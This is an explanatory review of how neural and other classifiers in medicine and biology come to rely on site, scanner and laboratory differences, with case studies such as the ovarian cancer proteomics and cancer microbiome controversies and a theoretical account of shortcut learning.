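# Site and laboratory effects in neural classifiers: how models come to rely on where data were collected

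## How the place and instrument of collection alter data

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, for example by marking a slide of tissue as "tumour" or "no tumour". Each example comes from a site, meaning the hospital, laboratory or instrument that produced it. Sites use different chemicals, machines and software, and these differences show in the data. If most of the tumour slides in a training set came from one hospital, a classifier can score well by recognising that hospital's slides. It will then fail on new data in which tumours are not linked to that hospital. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from medicine and biology, where archives often record the origin of each sample.

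### A tissue slide, from surgery to image file

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, describe how tissue removed by a surgeon usually becomes a pathology slide. Staff first harden the tissue in a fixative, normally 10% formalin. Too long in the fixative can change how the tissue later takes up dye. Increasingly strong alcohol baths then remove the water, xylene removes the alcohol, and hot paraffin wax fills the tissue and sets into a block. A technician cuts thin slices from the block and stains them with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest of the cell pink. A scanner then makes the image file. Staff freeze some tissue instead of putting it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts, as Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific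 digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*.

Laboratories choose their own settings at most of these steps, including how thickly to slice the tissue. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses between 0.5 and 10 micrometres. One technician cut all the slices on one machine, and all the slides were stained in one run and scanned on one scanner, so little except thickness could vary. Thicker slices came out darker and blurrier, and the measured area of the nuclei grew with thickness up to 4 micrometres. Routine laboratories cut slices 2 to 5 micrometres thick. According to *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, the usual target is 3 to 4 micrometres in Japan and 4 to 5 in the United States, so slides from the two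 countries can differ in brightness even if the patients do not.

Staining adds more variation. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* measured dye uptake on slides coated with a dye-absorbing film and found that it rose linearly with staining time. Dyes also degrade with storage and temperature, and pathologists prefer different amounts of each colour. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* notes that the field still has no universally accepted objective standard. Laboratories rarely record the concentrations, temperatures and dye batches they used, so nobody can reconstruct them for an old archive.

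The scanner also affects how the image looks. Xu and colleagues give the example of one set of breast cancer slides scanned on two machines. One machine produced images with an overall pink hue, while the other's were more purple. Saving the file can also add compression artefacts.

### A chest X-ray

An X-ray machine's generator produces the beam and its detector records what passes through the body, and both affect the image. Mobile machines, which staff wheel to the bedside, have less power than fixed ones and usually give noisier images, as Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*. Older computed-radiography detectors typically give poorer images than digital ones at the same dose.

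The direction of the X-ray beam also affects the image. Patients who can stand usually get a posteroanterior view, in which the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to move often get an anteroposterior view, in which it passes from front to back. The heart is then farther from the detector, so it looks larger than it is.

Radiographers place a marker in the field of view to show which side of the body is left, because the image alone does not show this reliably. The marker's shape and position can vary between hospitals. Software then processes the raw image so that a radiologist can read it, and manufacturers use different algorithms. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* reports that the British breast screening programme does not routinely keep unprocessed mammograms because storage costs too much, so researchers cannot later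 process them all in the same way. Images can also differ between departments of one hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that an emergency department's machines stored images with black and white reversed, while the wards used another manufacturer's machines.

### Different processing or different patients

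Four terms recur in this literature.

- A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples that comes from how people processed or measured them. Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, define it as a difference "not attributable to the biological signal of interest".
- A site signature is the set of features from which one could recognise the site, whatever their cause. It includes batch effects, and it also includes differences between the patients.
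- A confounder is a variable associated with both the input and the label, so that it predicts the label without being what the classifier is supposed to detect. Here the confounder is usually the site.
- A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the place where people will use the model. A hospital's side marker becomes a shortcut when that hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases.

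*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes differences in patients from differences in processing. It uses Z for the patient's true anatomy and X for the image, an imperfect measurement of Z. A hospital that treats older people has a different distribution of Z, while a different scanner produces a different X from the same Z. Both differences occur in the paper's example, in which researchers train a model on brain scans of mostly older patients from a powerful 3-tesla scanner, and a clinic then uses it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines and patients of other ages.

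In collected data, the effects of how an image was taken are often impossible to separate from differences between the patients. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) compared front-to-back and back-to-front views in 112,104 chest X-rays from one public dataset. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high in front-to-back images. The odds of a label of enlarged heart were only 1.19 times as high, which fits the known magnification of the heart in that view. The much larger ratio for consolidation could reflect posture, the greater sickness of patients who cannot stand, or both. Yayan notes that settling this would require both views of the same patients, which the dataset lacks.

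*SCORPION* (2025) is a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, giving 2,400 aligned image patches. Because the tissue is the same, any difference among the five images of a sample comes from the scanning. Public archives offer no such control. In the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of tumour samples from many hospitals, Howard and colleagues found that breast cancer patients differed between contributing hospitals in hormone receptor status and in every demographic characteristic they checked. A correction that makes the hospitals' slides look alike could therefore remove some biological differences along with the differences in staining.

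### Batch effects in genomics

Biologists encountered this problem well before anyone studied it in neural networks. Microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, could be processed only in limited numbers at a time. A large study therefore stretched over many days, reagent lots and technicians, each of which could shift the measurements. *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data* (Leek, Scharpf and colleagues, 2010) surveyed published data from several technologies and found such shifts, called batch effects, to be widespread. Leek, Scharpf and colleagues argued that the serious harm comes when batches correlate with the outcome under study. If a laboratory runs its patients' samples one week and the healthy controls' the next, a change of reagent between the two can be mistaken for an effect of the disease. Statisticians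 had already developed corrections, including ComBat in 2007.

Sequencing, which replaced microarrays for many purposes, is also prone to batch effects. These effects were well known in the Cancer Genome Atlas's genetic data before Howard and colleagues looked for them in its slide images. *Revisiting batch effect correction* describes how identical blood samples can give substantially different data in separate batches, and calls the problem of correcting for these effects still ill-defined.

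### Networks, embeddings and tests

Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. Each layer combines the results of the one before, so early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters until the outputs match the labels, but it does nothing to separate medically meaningful patterns from those introduced by the scanner.

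A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, often without labels, for reuse in many tasks. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Researchers commonly leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on the embeddings, as in the prostate cancer study *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024).

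Embeddings can carry traces of where data were collected. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots the embeddings that one pathology model, H-Optimus-0, produced for a dataset designed to separate the effects of scanner and stain from those of the tissue. With the stain held fixed, each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different position, which suggests that changing the scanner adds a nearly constant offset. The plot is a simplified projection and could hide more complicated differences. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an evaluation of 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres, which also found persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation.

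Developers divide their data into a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for monitoring training, and a test set held back until the end. An internal test uses new samples from the training sites, while an external test uses samples from other sites. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

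Shin and colleagues trained a network to find lung abnormalities in X-rays from one machine type at a Vietnamese hospital. Without special image processing, its AUROC was 0.966 in the internal test and 0.937, 0.899, 0.898 and 0.658 at four Indonesian hospitals. The Vietnamese patients had symptoms and the Indonesian ones had come for check-ups, so the patients differed as well as the machines. But all four Indonesian groups were check-up patients, and a version using images with evened-out grey levels scored 0.917 at the hospital where the original scored 0.658. Image appearance therefore explains most of the failure at that hospital.

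AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. A model can keep its AUROC on a new scanner while its predicted probabilities shift, so that cases given a 20% risk no longer turn out positive 20% of the time. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study that found this pattern when the same slides were scanned on different scanners.

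### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Taxonomies vary, but three kinds of shift matter most for site effects.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same, and names scanners and imaging protocols among the common causes. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) measured the effect of the scanner alone on models that find dividing cells in breast tumours. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were right. Models averaged 0.683 on images from the scanner they had trained on, and 0.325 when they had trained on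 a single other scanner. The size of the effect depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports losses in 11 of 14 comparisons, with the largest average loss for MRI and the smallest for CT.

These losses can occur without a shortcut. Each of Aubreville's models was trained on data from one scanner, so the scanner could not help predict the label. A drop in performance at a new site alone is therefore weak evidence that a model had learned to recognise the sites it was trained on.

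Prevalence is the share of samples labelled positive, and prevalence shift is a change in label rates, P(Y). In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at one hospital system and 1.2% at another. Some differences in label rates come from how samples are labelled. Castro and colleagues note that centres may use different grading scales or readers with different experience, and they treat this as a separate kind of shift.

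Correlation shift is a change in what a feature says about the label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, illustrate it with handwritten digits in red or green. Colour goes with the label in the training set, and in the test set the association flips. They measure the size of the shift over the features *z* that do not determine the label but occur in both datasets:

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\int\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|\,dz$$

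Here *p* describes the training data and *q* the test data. The sum measures how much the label probabilities for a given feature differ between the two datasets, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either. Suppose half the digits in each dataset are red and half are green. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green digits carry the label 1, and in the test data these percentages are reversed. Each colour then contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the total is 1.6 and half of it is 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

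When a dataset pools images from two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, any feature that marks an image as coming from the first system (a site signature) predicts pneumonia. The same feature is misleading at a third hospital that has similar markers or machines but few cases. The pooled data contain a site-label correlation, an association between where a sample was collected and its label. A network can exploit this correlation only because the systems' images differ, which lets it tell them apart, and their pneumonia rates differ, so telling them apart helps it predict the label.

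Reliance on a site signature is thus a problem of correlation shift, though real cases usually involve the other two kinds as well. A new hospital may bring features that never occurred in training, such as the colours of an unfamiliar scanner. Ye and colleagues classify such features separately, as diversity shift, and a classifier can fail on them even if it hasn't used a shortcut.

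## Case reports: classifiers that learned the laboratory

Outside researchers have reanalyzed published data shared by the original teams and found classifiers of blood proteins, microbial DNA and recorded speech that could reach high accuracy using only traces of the laboratory.

### A blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors find more than 80% of ovarian cancers at a late stage, when about 35% of patients survive for five years. More than 90% survive that long when the cancer is found at the first stage, according to *Serum Biomarkers Identification by Mass Spectrometry in High-Mortality Tumors*. In 2002 Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern in blood proteins could reveal the disease even at an early stage.

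Their test used a form of mass spectrometry called SELDI-TOF. A technician puts serum, the liquid part of blood, on a coated chip that binds certain proteins. A laser knocks the proteins off and gives them an electric charge, and an electric field drives them down a tube to a detector. Each protein's time of flight gives its mass-to-charge ratio, written m/z. The result for each patient is a spectrum, a list of signal strengths at 15,154 values of m/z. The team looked only for a pattern associated with cancer and did not identify the proteins.

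Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, describe how the software searched for a set of m/z values that separated cancer from normal spectra. It combined a genetic algorithm with a clustering step related to the self-organising map, an early kind of neural network that groups similar inputs. The program started with 1,500 candidate sets of 5 to 20 values each. For each set, it grouped spectra with similar readings at those values into clusters and labelled each cluster "cancer" or "normal" by majority vote. It then recombined the sets that produced the most correct labels and repeated the process for 250 generations.

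Petricoin's team trained the program on 50 women with cancer and 50 healthy women, chosen at random from 100 of each. Among the rest, it correctly labelled all 50 cancers and 47 of the 50 healthy women. It put 16 women with benign disease in a separate category, neither cancer nor normal. Random splitting protects against patterns that arise by chance in the training half, but not against a difference in how the cancer and healthy samples were processed, which is present in both halves.

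Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, biostatisticians at a Houston cancer centre, compared these spectra with two later datasets from the same group. The second dataset came from the same 216 blood samples, run on a different type of chip. The third came from 91 healthy women and 162 with cancer, and used the same type of chip as the second.

In the first dataset, the 16 benign spectra looked different from the other 200 but very similar to the spectra in the second dataset, where the benign samples did not stand out. The laboratory had therefore probably changed something, perhaps the chip, before it finished the first experiment. That would explain why the program put all 16 in a separate category.

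In the third dataset, readings at two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to assign all 253 women to the correct group. Both values lie in a region dominated by noise, and 2.79 is far too low for any protein. Baggerly and colleagues called the difference there "pure instrument artifact" and concluded that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. The five m/z values reported for the second dataset did not separate the groups in the third.

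The evidence about the original cancer result is less direct because Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the published classifier on the first two datasets. The posted files for those datasets had already undergone an irreversible background subtraction.

Petricoin's team argued in a 2004 rebuttal that readings at very low m/z were unreliable, that they might reflect poorly understood small molecules, and that the laboratory had mixed patients and controls at random on every chip. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris replied in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007) that by December 2004 the team's own website described the samples in the third dataset as not randomised.

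The rebuttal also cited another group's finding that 18 m/z values chosen on the second dataset perfectly separated cancer patients from healthy women in the third. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did nearly as well. At 13 of the 18 published values, the difference between patients and healthy women reversed direction from one dataset to the other, which should not happen with a real marker of the disease.

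A later dataset from a higher-resolution machine had a similar flaw. The laboratory ran all the controls before any of the cancer samples, and a breakdown mainly affected the later runs. The team answered that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise the samples, but the order still made the time of the run a confounder.

According to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the *Lancet* paper received a few thousand citations, and the failure of high-profile results like it hurt the field's reputation for a while. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the design of the experiments, not mass spectrometry itself. Running the samples in random order would have prevented much of the trouble.

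### Cancer types from microbial DNA

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020) that different cancers carry different mixtures of microbes, and that a classifier could use microbial DNA and RNA to tell the cancers apart. They also reported separating 69 healthy people from 100 cancer patients using microbial fragments in blood plasma. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), the paper had been cited 610 times and was key to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma.

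Most of the data came from the Cancer Genome Atlas. Its contributors had sequenced tumours to study human genes, so almost all of the short fragments, called reads, were human. Poore's team kept the few that did not match the human genome and compared them with a database of microbial genomes. This gave counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples. The team normalised the counts to remove batch effects and trained classifiers on the result. Most of the classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate.

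Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023) became suspicious because many of the genera the classifiers relied on had no plausible link to human disease. The strongest predictor of one adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus.

Gihawi and colleagues found two errors, the first of which was in the read counts. Many reads that had not matched the human genome were still human, and some draft bacterial genomes in the database contained human DNA by mistake. Human reads matched this DNA and were counted as bacterial. In one bladder tumour, Poore's team had counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found one.

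The second error was in the two-stage normalisation, which gave samples of some cancers distinctive values even where every count was zero.

1. A method called Voom converts each count to a logarithm, relative to the total for the sample. With *r* reads from a genus and *R* reads in all, the standard formula is

$$v=\log_2\left(\frac{r+0.5}{R+1}\times 10^6\right)$$

The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. As a result, the value of a zero count depends on the sample's total reads, and is about −1.0 in a sample with 1,000,000 reads and about 2.3 in a sample with 100,000.

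2. Supervised normalisation (SNM) then estimates how far technical variables, such as the sequencing centre, have shifted the values, and adjusts for this. Suppose it lowers a genus's values by 0.4 for one centre and raises them by 0.1 for another. Two samples that had the same value now differ by 0.5, and the difference shows which centre each came from.

The centres handled different cancers. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, report that ten cancer types, including the adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina, while Washington University contributed only four. An adjustment for the centre could therefore carry information about the cancer type, even if the software never received the type as an input. Zhu and colleagues regard this as the cause of the false signal, but Gihawi and colleagues wrote that they did not know exactly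 where the procedure had gone wrong.

All 79 samples of the adrenal cancer had zero reads of the shrimp virus, yet after normalisation 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655. A single cut-off at that value could therefore pick out 90% of the adrenal cancer samples and only 77 others.

Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and genera for which every count was zero, replaced the zeros with their normalised values, and ran the original code on 12,803 tumours. The classifiers had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90, so they typically found 94% of the cancers of a given type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, they matched or beat the published models.

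Poore's team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, February 2024). The team found human sequence in only about 1% of the genomes in its database, and removing every affected genus made little difference to the classifiers. It also trained classifiers separately within each sequencing centre. Those trained on raw counts worked as well as those trained on normalised values, and both relied on similar genera. The team conceded that cancer types were unevenly spread across centres and hospitals, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory indirectly add information about cancer type to the data, but judged the practical effect minimal.

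The comparison within centres is evidence that something besides the normalisation distinguishes the cancers, but it is a poor test of the alleged fault. Adjusting for a centre shifts all its samples together, so comparing samples within one centre cannot reveal a marker that distinguishes it from other centres.

Austin and Korem (2025), who had also signed the team's reply, raised a stronger objection in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They used a simpler transformation that divides each value by an average for the same sample and takes the logarithm. It uses no labels and no information from other samples, so it cannot leak the cancer type. In simulated data it still turned an empty column into a perfect predictor, because the averages differed between the two groups. It also produced values linked to cancer type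 in three of the four examples that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. Informative values in an empty column therefore do not prove a leak. Austin and Korem added that they had not ruled one out, and that their analysis did not validate the 2020 findings. Salzberg (2025) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Austin and Korem*.

Even if Sepich-Poore and colleagues are right about the transformation, the laboratory could still be the source of the signal. The values that the transformation puts in an empty column depend on the rest of the sample, which can depend on where the sample was sequenced. Sepich-Poore and colleagues found unusually few microbial reads in RNA samples from North Carolina, the only source of the adrenal cancer samples.

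*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. The notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, said that some findings were affected and their conclusions "no longer supported", and that all the authors agreed. Rob Knight, who led the study, said through a spokesperson that the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

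More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them in *Retraction Note* after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the reanalysis to 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. Steven Salzberg, who worked on both reanalyses, said in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* that the researchers had found no association between microbes and many types of cancer. Some well-known links still appeared, such as papillomavirus in cervical cancer.

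Zhu and colleagues also describe a related study of fungi in tumours, in which one sample appeared to contain 656,503 reads of a single fungus. Nearly all the reads matched the same stretch of 80 DNA letters, and 58 of those letters were identical to a sequence used in the sequencing process, so the reads came from laboratory material rather than a fungus.

The classifiers in the 2020 study used gradient boosting rather than neural networks. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees. But the problem was in the input values, and a single cut-off on one column was enough to exploit it. A neural network trained on the same table could learn that cut-off just as easily.

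### Impaired speech and silent recordings

Dysarthria is impaired speech caused by damage to the nervous system, as in cerebral palsy. To test classifiers that detect it, many researchers have used two databases, UA-Speech and TORGO, which contain recordings of patients and healthy speakers. Both databases were intended for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can even be useful.

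Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, suspected that the patients' recordings were noisier than those of healthy speakers. They estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when speech is louder relative to the background. On average, the patients' recordings were clearly noisier in both databases, though the ratio varied widely within each group. It averaged 3.7 decibels for healthy speakers and −7.6 for patients in UA-Speech, and 2.1 and −4.0 in TORGO.

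They then used speech-recognition software to separate the speech in each recording from the non-speech, and trained seven types of classifier on each separately. In every round they held out one speaker for testing, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a voice from its training data. The table gives the percentage of speakers classified correctly by each of five of the seven classifiers.

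| Classifier | UA-Speech: speech | UA-Speech: no speech | TORGO: speech | TORGO: no speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on standard sound features (MFCCs) | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Convolutional network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec2, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| wav2vec2, unchanged | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

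Most of the classifiers did at least as well on segments without speech as on segments with speech, and in TORGO some did far better without it. The exceptions used wav2vec2, a foundation model for speech. With its weights unchanged, it scored close to chance on both kinds of segment. Schu and colleagues attribute its insensitivity to noise to the large amount of noisy speech in its training data. But it didn't solve the problem, because it barely detected dysarthria from speech either. After fine-tuning on UA-Speech, it too could classify speakers from the segments without speech.

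The "silent" segments may have included breaths or bits of speech that the software missed, and it is more likely to miss speech from patients who are hard to understand. *Interpretable Deep Learning Model for the Detection and Reconstruction of Dysarthric Speech*, an earlier study of UA-Speech from 2019, described silence removal as too inaccurate for such patients. But leftover speech would not readily explain the TORGO results, because several classifiers did much worse on the speech itself than on the silent segments.

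The 2019 study rescaled each recorded word to the same average and spread to control for recording conditions. This evens out differences in volume, but it rescales speech and background noise together, so a noisy recording stays noisy.

The databases remain useful for their original purpose, because a system that transcribes impaired speech cannot infer the patient's words from how noisy the recording is. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) used both databases to test such systems and left TORGO's healthy speakers out of training.

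### What case reports can establish

A case report can prove that a classifier can score well without the information it is supposed to use, and can often show how. Tests on inputs that should contain no answer, such as silence, are especially good at this if the inputs really are empty. Austin and Korem objected that the columns of zeros were not empty.

It is harder to work out how much of a published score came from the laboratory. Classifiers trained only on the speech segments in UA-Speech were also accurate, but those segments contain both the effects of the impairment and the background noise, so either could explain the accuracy. Baggerly and colleagues found m/z values outside the noise region that separated cancer samples from normal ones well, but could not tell whether disease or processing was responsible.

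Case reports also cannot show how common the problem is. Researchers tend to reanalyse a study when its results look too good or its predictors look strange. A shrimp virus in an adrenal tumour looks suspicious, but a common gut bacterium might not have. Reanalysis also requires access to the data, and in 2004 Baggerly and colleagues knew of only one or two other groups that had released comparable spectra. Further examples, such as the COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, add to the known failures but don't show how many classifiers are free of the problem. Estimating a rate would require testing many classifiers, chosen regardless of whether anyone already suspected a fault.

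## Theory: why using the site lowers training error

A classifier can come to rely on the site where data were collected even when nothing is wrong with its training. Training reduces the model's error on the data supplied, and when label rates differ between sites, using the site reduces that error.

### The site as prior information

Suppose that a chest X-ray carries two kinds of information: the appearance of the lungs, *v*, and a site signature that reveals the hospital, *s*. Let $\pi_s$ be the prevalence of pneumonia at that hospital. Suppose also that a given lung appearance means the same thing everywhere, so that its frequency among patients with pneumonia, and its frequency among patients without it, do not vary between hospitals. Bayes' rule then gives

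$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid v,s)}{P(y=0\mid v,s)}=\log\frac{p(v\mid y=1)}{p(v\mid y=0)}+\log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The left side is the log-odds of pneumonia, which is the logarithm of the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that they don't. The first term on the right is the evidence from the lungs, expressed as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times as common this appearance is in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The last term is the log-odds of pneumonia at that hospital before anyone looks at the image. The best possible model of the pooled data adds the two terms, so it has to use the site.

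Zech and colleagues studied X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows what a faint shadow with a likelihood ratio of 2 would imply at each site.

| Site | Prevalence | Odds before the image | Odds after the shadow | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 34.2% | 0.520 | 1.040 | 51% |
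| NIH | 1.2% | 0.0121 | 0.0243 | 2.4% |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.0101 | 0.0202 | 2.0% |

The odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai are about 43 times those at NIH. For a model trained on data from both, recognising the hospital helps predict pneumonia as much as a lung finding that is 43 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it.

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The lowest log loss a model can reach from the lungs alone is the conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*V*). With the site as well, it is *H*(*Y*|*V*,*S*). The difference is the information that the site adds about the label:

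$$H(Y\mid V)-H(Y\mid V,S)=I(Y;S\mid V)\ge 0$$

The gain from using the site is zero only if the site adds nothing to what the lungs already show. Two models that ignore the lungs illustrate how large the gain can be on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. One predicts the pooled prevalence of 10.3% for every image and has a log loss of 0.477 bits per image. The other predicts the prevalence at each image's own hospital and has a log loss of 0.323 bits, about a third less. Accuracy would not show this gain, because neither model gives any image a probability above 50%.

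This inequality holds whether or not a given lung appearance is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at every site. The additive formula assumes that it is, which is only roughly true of these X-rays. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The same shadow was therefore more likely to be labelled pneumonia at Mount Sinai, so recognising the hospital helps a network predict the label in this way too.

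Usually nobody tells the network where an image came from, so it has to infer this from the image. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the best prediction in this situation as

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_e P(y\mid x,e)\,P(e\mid x)$$

where *x* is the whole image and *e* is the environment, here the hospital. If the image leaves no doubt about the hospital, the sum reduces to the prediction for that hospital. If an image with the faint shadow could equally well have come from Mount Sinai or NIH, the prediction is midway between 51% and 2.4%, or about 27%.

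Suppose a model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images is used in Indiana, where the images happen to look like Mount Sinai's. The model gives patients with the shadow a 51% chance of pneumonia, but their true chance is 2.0%.

If all of Indiana's images look like Mount Sinai's, this mistake adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The ranking gets worse when only some of the images look like Mount Sinai's. Suppose one Indiana machine produces images like Mount Sinai's and another produces images like NIH's. A patient on the first machine whose lungs show clear evidence against pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, gets a probability of 4.9%. A patient on the second machine who has the shadow gets 2.4%, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

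### The AUROC of a model that only sorts by hospital

Consider a model that gives every Mount Sinai image the same score and every NIH image the same lower score. Let *a* be the share of all positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of all negative images that do. The model ranks a positive and a negative image correctly if the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. If both come from the same place they tie, which counts as half:

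$$\mathrm{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\left[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\right]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 positives among 42,396 images, and NIH supplied 1,353 among 112,120. Mount Sinai's share of the positives, *a*, is therefore 14,515/15,868, or 0.915, and its share of the negatives, *b*, is 27,881/138,648, or 0.201. A model that uses only the site has an AUROC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran such a model on their test set, a sample of 30,450 of these images, and obtained 0.861.

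A model can thus reach a respectable AUROC on the pooled data from the hospital's identity alone, with no information about the lungs. The calculation does not measure how much of a trained network's score came from the hospital, because a network that used information about the lungs could reach the same score.

### Simplicity bias

On this account, the site should stop helping to predict the diagnosis when the image alone is enough to determine it. In practice, networks may still rely on the site because training tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

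In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature each predicted the label perfectly. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. In one dataset, each image was a handwritten digit stacked with a photograph. One class paired 0s with cars and the other paired 1s with trucks. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. In synthetic data, networks still favored the simple feature when it allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. A metal side marker in the corner of an X-ray is likewise probably easier to learn than a subtle change in the lungs.

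*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) traces a similar preference to how gradient training works. It studies linear tasks in which one feature perfectly predicts the label and another, the shortcut, usually matches the label. Standard training is biased towards the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin, and in these tasks that classifier depends more on the shortcut. The model overfits to the examples where the shortcut fails, so its training loss approaches zero on those examples too. A low training loss therefore does not prove that a model has found the right feature.

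*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a two-layer nonlinear network. The correct label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone. A third bit, the shortcut, disagrees with the label in only a fraction λ of the examples. Early in training, the weights on the shortcut grow much more than those on the true rule. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to further updates, so the weights on the true rule hardly grow from then on.

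If λ is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails. This happens even when there is enough data that the model would have learned the true rule had the shortcut been absent. In simulations with a larger λ, some neurons learned the true rule later in training, while others kept the shortcut. Most pooled hospital data is probably closer to the larger-λ case, since few hospitals have only sick or only healthy patients. But the theorem concerns an artificial task with balanced labels, so it doesn't give a threshold for real X-rays.

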